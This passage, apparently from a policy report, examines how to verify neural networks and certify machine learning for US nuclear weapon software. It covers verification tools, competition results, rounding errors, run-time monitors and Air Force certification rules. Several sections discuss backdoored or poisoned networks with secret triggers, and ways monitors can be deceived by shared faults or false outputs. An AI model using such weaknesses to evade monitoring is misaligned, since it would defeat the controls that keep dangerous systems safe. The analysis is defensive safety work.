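Verifiers for larger networks combine these ideas in two main ways. A solver-based verifier turns the network into a logic problem in which each neuron either receives a negative value and outputs zero, or receives a value of at least zero and outputs it unchanged. The solver then looks for an input that violates the property. Any such input gives engineers a concrete failure to study, and showing that none exists proves the property.

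If *n* neurons could each be either zero or active, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. A bound-propagation verifier tries to avoid most of them by computing bounds layer by layer through the network. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two, for example by treating one neuron as zero in one half and active in the other, and computes the bounds again for each half.

Some verifiers stop without splitting. These can be sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved, but incomplete, meaning they sometimes give no answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows very rapidly in the worst case. Tools that scale to large networks are therefore usually incomplete.

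### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early test used ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. In 2017, researchers defined ten properties for 45 experimental networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. One property required that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Verifying a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

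These networks are now an easy benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47, which ordinary testing might have missed.

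In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and disproving 1,182. The networks ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million. The table shows the tool's results on five groups of problems.

| Network's task | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that control systems stay safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
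| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generating road images and estimating distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. The networks for generating road images are large, but the properties let only five inputs vary, while all 3,072 can vary for the photographs. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The photograph benchmark, for instance, excluded images that a simple method could already verify.

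The first row is the most encouraging for a small weapon controller. Its properties cover the entire permitted range of the system's state, which is described by two to six numbers, rather than small regions around chosen examples. This is much closer to what nuclear safety rules require.

The computation needed for verification still rises steeply on harder problems. Ladner and colleagues report a test of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 658 of 10,000 images, and on 1,433 with a wider version of the same network.

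Verifiers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. An AI coding agent largely built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Nuclear reviewers could not simply accept such a tool's answer. They would want it to produce a proof that a small, separate checker could confirm, as in Anthropic's project. The competition's organizers list such proofs as a long-term goal.

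Large language models remain far beyond these methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million weights. For 40% of 50 text samples, its method certified that the model's next word would not change if the numbers representing the text moved very slightly. These certificates are strong evidence rather than proofs, because the calculation included a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by experiment after a smaller one gave some false results. The certificates also do not cover a different wording of the text.

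### When the arithmetic breaks the proof

Most verifiers model networks using real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. On real numbers, the two-neuron network gives exactly 1 for every input above 1. In the 16-bit format BF16, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. If *x* is 258, the computer rounds *x* − 1 from 257 to 256, and the network outputs 258 − 256 = 2. If *x* is 260, the output is 0. A proof that the output never exceeds 1 would be correct for real numbers, but the deployed network would violate it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the network also outputs 2 when *x* is 16,777,218.

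Earlier editions of the competition dealt with this problem by accepting counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as right. In 2026 the organizers ran each counterexample through one fixed version of the network software and required the input to meet the conditions exactly. They acknowledged that results very close to a limit could still change with the details of the arithmetic.

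Engineers can leave a margin for rounding. If they prove that the real-number output never exceeds 1 and that rounding adds at most 0.01, the deployed output cannot exceed 1.01, which is within a limit of 1.5. Sandia researchers have investigated ways to compute the worst-case rounding error automatically, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems using formal methods and automated reasoning* notes that rounding errors have caused deaths. The error calculation has to use the same order of additions as the fielded program. For a small network, it may be simpler to use whole-number arithmetic and prove the property for the exact calculation the weapon computer performs.

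### "This is a missile launch" has no formula

Faster computers and better tools will help with cost and rounding. They cannot help if engineers have no property to prove.

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead and approaching" becomes a few inequalities. An early-warning network might instead receive an infrared image from a satellite, and nobody has a formula over its pixels that is true exactly when the image shows a missile launch. Such a formula could detect launches by itself, so the military would not need the network.

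Researchers usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by a small amount. This rules out some attacks but covers a tiny fraction of possible images. For a 16-by-16 image with 256 brightness levels, allowing each pixel to move by up to two levels gives about 10¹⁷⁹ images around one example, out of about 10⁶¹⁶ possible images. Most of the possible images are noise that no sensor would produce, but a million proved examples could still all miss an unusual launch. The proof also relies on a person having labelled each example correctly.

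One way around this is to describe the images through a simulator. In the competition's road-image problems, one network takes a chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and generates a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Because the chosen distance is an input, a formula can require the estimate to stay close to it. A similar simulator could generate rocket plumes of known size and brightness. However, the proof would cover only plumes the simulator could produce, and an adversary might design a missile whose plume looked different.

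A language model has too many possible text inputs to list. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof over all inputs is feasible only if some rule describes them compactly. A rule such as "four digits followed by a unit" would make the set manageable, but it would also remove most of the reason to use a language model.

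Partial specifications can still be worth proving. The problems about aircraft parts include monotonicity, which means that changing an input in one direction never moves the output in the wrong direction. For the imagined maintenance network, reviewers could require that a rise in a component's leakage current never makes the network more likely to pass it. Proving this would rule out some faults and some backdoors without a complete definition of a good component.

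### A proved monitor around an unproved network

Engineers could instead leave the network unproved and put a simple, proved program between it and anything dangerous. Suppose a network decides when to send the "arm" event to the state machine from the beginning of this section. The model checker has already considered every event in every reachable state, so the controller would never be armed without consent, even if the network's weights were faulty, backdoored or changed every month.

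This strong result takes very little effort because the proof covers four states whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. But it assumes that the network can only send events and cannot write to the controller's memory, so it depends on the same partitioning as the Air Force's rules for frequently updated software.

The monitor can enforce only conditions on information that it receives, so it cannot check whether the crew had good reason to consent. If the network also produced the picture that persuaded them, and that picture was false, their consent would still be valid and the proof would still hold.

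Suppose a monitor accepts the navigation network's position only if it is within *L* metres of the inertial system's estimate, and the inertial system is never wrong by more than *D* metres. Engineers can then prove that every accepted position is within *L* + *D* metres of the true one. But if *L* is smaller than *D*, the monitor can reject a correct position when the inertial system has drifted by more than *L*. To avoid that, *L* must be at least *D*, so the guaranteed error limit is at least 2*D*. If *D* is 800 metres, that is at least 1,600 metres, twice the limit for the inertial system alone.

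So the network may make the missile more accurate on most flights, but this monitor makes the guaranteed limit worse. A guarantee better than 800 metres would require another trustworthy measurement or a proof about the network itself. The value of *D* is also an assumption about a physical device, and engineers have to support that assumption with tests.

A monitor also needs a safe response when it rejects the network's output. For arming or release, it can refuse the command and leave the weapon safe. Early warning has no such default, because suppressing a doubtful warning may hide a real attack and passing it on may start a false alarm. The monitor can leave the decision to a person by sending the warning with a note that the check failed, but that person may have only minutes to find other evidence.

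## Proposed certification criteria for machine learning

A proved monitor is one way to allow the use of a neural network in a weapon system, but the Air Force has published no criteria for certifying a network, with or without a monitor. The law on AI in nuclear systems mostly concerns who decides to use a weapon. Anyone seeking to certify a network therefore has to borrow criteria from the rules for ordinary software or from other industries.

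### The 2025 rewrite and the rules in force

In June 2025, the Air Force Safety Center had an opportunity to add certification criteria for machine learning. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day conference at which more than 80 weapons safety experts, including people from industry and other agencies, worked on a new edition of the software manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology and give acquisition programmes more flexibility. The announcement did not mention machine learning.

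The new edition does not seem to have been published. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications website still carried the August 2022 text, which contains nothing on machine learning and predates the Inspector General's 2024 recommendations on independent reviewers.

For now, a program office that wanted to use a neural network near a Critical Signal would probably have to request deviations. The Department of the Air Force tells offices to request one if they cannot meet a requirement or are unsure whether they can. An office using a neural network could be unsure about a dozen requirements at once, and the Safety Center would have to decide each case without general criteria.

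The manual exempts some software in essential facility systems, such as software built into a commercial component, provided that it is the same in every copy, nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorization, and the facility uses the component as its designers intended. The exemption does not depend on how the manufacturer made the software, so a commercial controller containing a small trained network might qualify and need no deviation. The program office should still describe the software and explain the exclusion.

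The Air Force would not need a new law to write criteria, because the Department of Defense makes each military department responsible for its own surety design and evaluation criteria. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction also calls for assessments of threats from "emerging and disruptive technologies", but does not mention AI.

The Department of Energy reissued its nuclear weapon orders in August 2026, and they do not appear to contain specific rules for AI. The department's definition of digital assurance includes software, processors, memory and programmable chips as examples of digital technologies. The list is open-ended, so it could cover a trained model, but the order does not specify what evidence a model would need.

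### Law and policy on AI

Congress has concentrated on human control. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2026 act is broader but less specific to nuclear weapons. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. Another requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses. This framework could help the Safety Center, but a general assessment of a model would not show that the model can never send a Critical Signal without authorization.

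The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill emphasizes human judgment and responsibility while urging the military to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. A summary by PolicyRisk adds that it would ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch. It would also require rules on testing, verification and human oversight before the military prototypes, formally develops or fields weapons with AI. The nuclear forces provisions in a House subcommittee's text, which the House Armed Services Committee published, concern a regular report on the stockpile and a space launch complex. Congress was still working on the final act in early December 2026.

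Even if the Senate's ban becomes law, it would not solve most of the certification problem. The ban would presumably allow a network that estimates a missile's position, since that network does not decide whether to launch the missile. The Safety Center would still have to judge whether the network's estimates were safe enough for navigation validation.

The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, requires realistic testing, and further testing if machine learning changes how a system operates. This would prevent an untested update from entering service. But testing alone cannot show that a system meets a negative requirement, meaning a requirement that something never happen.

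### Few proposals for nuclear weapons

Very few public proposals exist for certifying machine learning under the four surety standards. Sandia researchers have published work on proving properties of ordinary digital controllers, and military officers have suggested uses for AI in command systems. Neither group appears to have published criteria for certifying a trained network in nuclear critical software.

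The Air Force could take four broad positions on learned components: exclude them, put them behind a monitor, write separate criteria for them, or judge them by quantified risk. Most of the people who have argued for these ideas were writing about aircraft, power stations or ordinary software, so it would be misleading to present them as rival camps in a debate about nuclear weapons.

### Keeping learned components out

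The simplest rule would exclude learned components from nuclear critical software. No US agency seems to have announced such a rule, but the current manual nearly excludes them in practice because reviewers cannot read a network's weights as they read source code.

The Energy Department's approach to its own work on nuclear explosives offers some support for using an ordinary program instead of a neural network when the program can do the job. The department's engineers must eliminate a hazard unless that is impossible or impractical. In that case, they should use design features, preferably passive ones, and turn to administrative controls only when design features will not work. By the same logic, leaving out the network eliminates a hazard that a monitor would only contain.

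A ban would need to define "learned", which is difficult because weapon software can contain numbers that engineers fitted to measurements. For example, if an accelerometer reads slightly high when it is warm, a program may correct the reading by dividing it by 1 + *k*(*T* − 20), where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. Engineers find *k* by measuring at many temperatures and choosing the value that gives the smallest error, which makes the correction a learned model with one weight.

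A rule need not ban that correction, because a reviewer can plot it over the accelerometer's whole temperature range, but the reviewer could not do the same for a network with a million weights and hundreds of inputs. A sensible rule would therefore depend on whether reviewers can establish what the component does over its full range of inputs, regardless of how its developers found its parameters.

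A complete ban could also make some weapons less safe. Defense Department policy is to improve weapon systems with approved advanced safety technologies as far as practical. If a small network could detect an off-course missile more reliably than any ordinary program, excluding it would raise the chance of a nuclear explosion in the wrong place. This is a serious objection to banning small networks, but a much weaker one to banning large language models, because it is hard to think of a safety function close to a Critical Signal that would need one.

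### Admitting them behind a monitor

Aerospace engineers have developed the second position furthest, which they call run-time assurance. A complex function controls the aircraft while a simpler, certified monitor watches and switches to a backup if the aircraft approaches a limit. ASTM International has published a standard practice for this (F3269), and researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory have applied the idea to neural networks. Their work concerns aircraft and spacecraft control rather than nuclear weapons.

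The Air Force's software manual contains two partial precedents. The first is a "keep alive" device, which can reduce the work of proving that the main processor's software is reliable, although the manual recommends it only for prearm consent and authorization. The second is a rule that lets nuclear critical software use data from items the Air Force has not certified, such as inertial sensors and flight controls, if the software validates every message down to the bit level and checks that each value is allowed.

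A frozen network in a separate unit could supply its output under the same rule, but the check would be weak. It would reject an impossible latitude, such as 95 degrees, but accept a latitude of 45 degrees when the missile was really at 46.

Better monitors compare the network's output with another source of information. Their value depends on how often the same problem misleads both. Suppose a network wrongly reports that a missile is on course once in 1,000 flights, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these errors. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is one in a million. But suppose 5% of the network's errors come from a sensor fault that always deceives the monitor too. The combined rate is then

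0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. That is 51 times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Making the monitor's own program perfect would hardly help.

A single monitor would also fall short of the Energy Department's standard for its own operations, which requires a second, independent measure to stop an accident if the first fails. The network could not count as one of the two measures, because its error would have started the problem. A weapon designer who followed that standard would need a second safeguard, such as a physical lock that the network's output cannot open.

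Engineers must also be able to state the limit exactly, as with the proved monitors described earlier, but they often cannot do this for recognition tasks.

### Adding criteria for data, weights and training

The Air Force could also keep its existing rules for ordinary code and write separate ones for networks. Nobody appears to have published a draft for nuclear weapons, but Britain's civil nuclear regulator has started similar work for its own industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2026) published a route map that outlines the core elements of a framework for assessing AI and sets out further work. The route map relates the risk of using a system to its autonomy and the consequences of failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the same regulator, examines how regulation could allow machine learning safely and how to deal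 with the uncertainty it brings.

Separate criteria for machine learning would have some precedent, because the software manual already accepts different kinds of evidence for different technologies. For example, some flash memory moves data so that no part wears out too soon, which makes the software harder to verify. The manual generally prohibits this where the stored data could affect Critical Signals, but it makes an exception if the developer tests the program that tracks the data on every possible combination of addresses. Reviewers could accept the same kind of evidence for a control network small enough to test on every input.

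Custom chips are another precedent. Reviewers cannot compile a chip and compare files, so they must verify that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the design's source code. After engineers convert a trained network for the weapon's processor, reviewers could similarly require proof that the converted version gives the same answers as the original, or stays within stated limits.

The manual's treatment of real-time operating systems is a more doubtful precedent. The developer does not have to analyse the source code of a mature system. Among other conditions, the manufacturer must have sold the system for at least five years and updated the core of its scheduler less than twice a year on average. A similar exemption for neural networks would not cover the leading language models, because their developers replace them within months. It would also be unsafe for older models, because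 years of use by many customers can reveal ordinary faults but could leave a backdoor with a secret trigger undetected.

### What civil aviation's criteria would supply

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has the most detailed criteria that nuclear certifiers could borrow. The agency wants engineers to show that they controlled errors throughout training, as well as test the finished model, an approach it calls learning assurance. It issued guidance in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

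The proposed data requirements would fill a gap in the Air Force's manual, which doesn't cover training data. Applicants would have to show that their data is accurate, complete, representative and traceable to its source. They would also have to keep the final test data separate from the training data, because a network trained on the test data could score well by memorizing it.

Applicants must also define the conditions in which the model will operate, known as the operational design domain. Suppose engineers classify a radar navigation network's flights by ten altitude bands, six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and four seasons, giving 1,200 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each, they would need about 3,000 independent tests per combination without a failure, or 3.6 million in total. The main benefit is that reviewers can see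 which combinations have no recordings, such as winter flights over mountains, before the network is used in those conditions.

A nuclear weapon's stockpile-to-target sequence already defines some of the operating conditions for a neural network in the weapon, and the Defense Department's 2024 definition of the sequence includes digital as well as physical environments. Civil criteria mainly concern whether a model works well inside its operating conditions, but the third surety standard also applies in a fire or a crash, when the network may receive readings unlike any in its training. Engineers would need to show that the weapon stays safe outside the network's operating conditions too.

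The agency's third contribution is evidence of generalization, meaning that a network performs about as well on new inputs as it did in training. Engineers can sometimes calculate a limit on the difference. In a simple version, if training could have produced any of *N* different networks and used *n* independent examples, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln *N* + 3)/(2*n*)).

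A network with 100 weights of 8 bits each has 256¹⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln *N* is about 555. With a million training examples, the last term is about 0.017. The network's error rate on new inputs could therefore be at most 1.7 percentage points higher than in training.

For a million weights, ln *N* is about 5.5 million, and the same calculation gives 1.67. This result is useless to engineers because an error rate can never exceed 1. They would need about 28 billion examples to reduce the term to one percentage point. Researchers have developed tighter formulas, but even a limit of 0.1% would be 1,000 times higher than one in a million. In practice, engineers would rely mostly on tests with separate data.

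### Where the civil criteria stop short

For nuclear use, the largest gap in the aviation agency's criteria is that they have no equivalent of the NSCCA's search for sabotage by insiders. The agency does ask applicants to assess information security, including attacks on a model's training data, but its criteria are written for developers who are trying to build a safe aircraft.

A sabotaged data set could pass all the usual checks. If engineers require 99.9% of labels to be correct, a set of a million examples can contain up to 1,000 wrong ones, and the poisoning experiments described earlier needed only 250 documents. Evidence of generalization would not rule out sabotage either, because it covers average error, and a secret trigger may almost never occur in ordinary data.

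The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) addresses this problem more directly. It requires documented evidence that nobody has subverted nuclear weapons or the tools and processes behind them. It also calls for security throughout design, sourcing and coding, and for protection against malicious content in the supply chain. For a neural network, these requirements could reasonably cover the people who label the data, the computers that train the model and any weights from an outside supplier. But the order does not explain how to check these things for a trained model, and it governs the Energy Department's work rather than the Air Force's software.

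A workable set of criteria would probably combine aviation's rules, to check whether engineers had trained the network carefully, with the controls on staff, data and random seeds described earlier, to guard against sabotage. Both sets of measures would be realistic for a small network trained inside the programme, but not for a commercial language model.

### Replacing fixed rules with quantified risk

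In 2017 the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board urged the service to base nuclear certification on quantified risk. Its argument was about certification in general, not neural networks in particular. For a neural network, this approach would mean estimating how likely the network is to cause an accident instead of checking whether it meets each rule about code.

This would avoid some perverse results. Suppose an ordinary program wrongly validates a missile's position once in 2,000 flights, and a network does so once in 10,000. Both are within the Air Force's limit of 1 in 1,000. Rules that demand readable code would favour the ordinary program, even though it is five times as likely to make this error. Under the Department of the Air Force's 2026 surety policy, risks should be "as low as reasonably possible consistent with mission requirements", which is hard to achieve without comparing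 risks.

Quantifying risk is also practical when the limit is fairly loose. A few thousand realistic simulated flights without a failure could support the 1-in-1,000 limit, but testing alone could not support the one-in-a-trillion limit for an inadvertent programmed launch.

Risk figures cannot reliably include sabotage. Suppose tests show that a network accidentally causes a dangerous failure at most once in a million missions. Analysts must also estimate the chance that the network contains a backdoor that an adversary would use. If their estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the total risk ranges from about 2 in a million to slightly over 1 in 1,000. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the backdoor estimate, which is not based on tests, and halving the accidental failure rate would barely change the upper figure.

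The Energy Department's order on nuclear explosive surety offers a more cautious model. It sets numerical limits on accidental detonation for new and refurbished warheads. However, it describes the wider surety standards, which include protection against malevolent acts, as qualitative, and requires contractors to evaluate compliance qualitatively. The Air Force could divide its criteria for neural networks in the same way, with numerical limits on accidental errors and fixed controls against sabotage.

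### The manual's requirements applied to two networks

The table applies the main requirements of the Air Force's software manual to two examples. The first is a small network with up to about a million weights. Its developer trained it under controlled conditions, froze it and runs it on a dedicated processor. The second is the Air Force's own frozen copy of a commercial language model with tens of billions of weights.

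"Yes" means the network could meet the requirement now. "New evidence" means it could do so only if the Safety Center accepted a different kind of evidence. "No" means no known method seems good enough. These are judgements based on the published rules and current research, not rulings by the Safety Center. A single "No" would prevent certification unless officials approved a deviation.

| Requirement | Small fixed network | Large language model |
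|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers write their own tests | Yes | Yes, if the vendor gives them full access |
| Developers trace safety requirements to the smallest unit of software | New evidence: trace them to data, tests and proved properties | No |
| Reviewers can understand and audit all source code | New evidence: formal proof, or tests of every input | No |
| Developers write the program in Ada, C or C++ | Yes, after converting the trained network | Yes, for the program that runs the model |
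| Developers fully review software from outside | Yes, if they train the network themselves | No |
| Execution is deterministic | Yes | Yes, with special routines and fixed hardware, but more slowly |
| Components that affect Critical Signals do not use general-purpose computers | Yes | No, on the servers that run these models today |
| Software meets its deadlines for Safing Commands in the worst case | Yes, because a simple network does the same amount of work for every input | No, on the same servers |
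| Reviewers rebuild the software and compare every bit | New evidence: repeat the training as well as the compilation | No, for existing commercial models |
| The fielded version matches the certified one | Yes | Yes, while the copy stays frozen |
| The system verifies all its files at each start | Yes | Yes, but this could take more than a minute |
| Software cannot modify its own or other programs' instructions | Yes | Yes, unless the model can write and run code |
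| The program contains no unused code | New evidence: statement coverage reveals little about the weights | No |
| A single-purpose routine checks every precondition before sending a Critical Signal | Yes, with an ordinary routine outside the network | Yes, in the same way |
| Software detects faults that affect Critical Signals and returns to a safe state | New evidence: a monitor with proved limits | No, because a wrong answer can look like a right one |
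| Software performs authorized functions "and nothing else" | New evidence: proof or tests covering every input, if engineers can specify the function exactly | No |
| Reviewers search for deliberate sabotage | New evidence: controlled training that reviewers can repeat | No |
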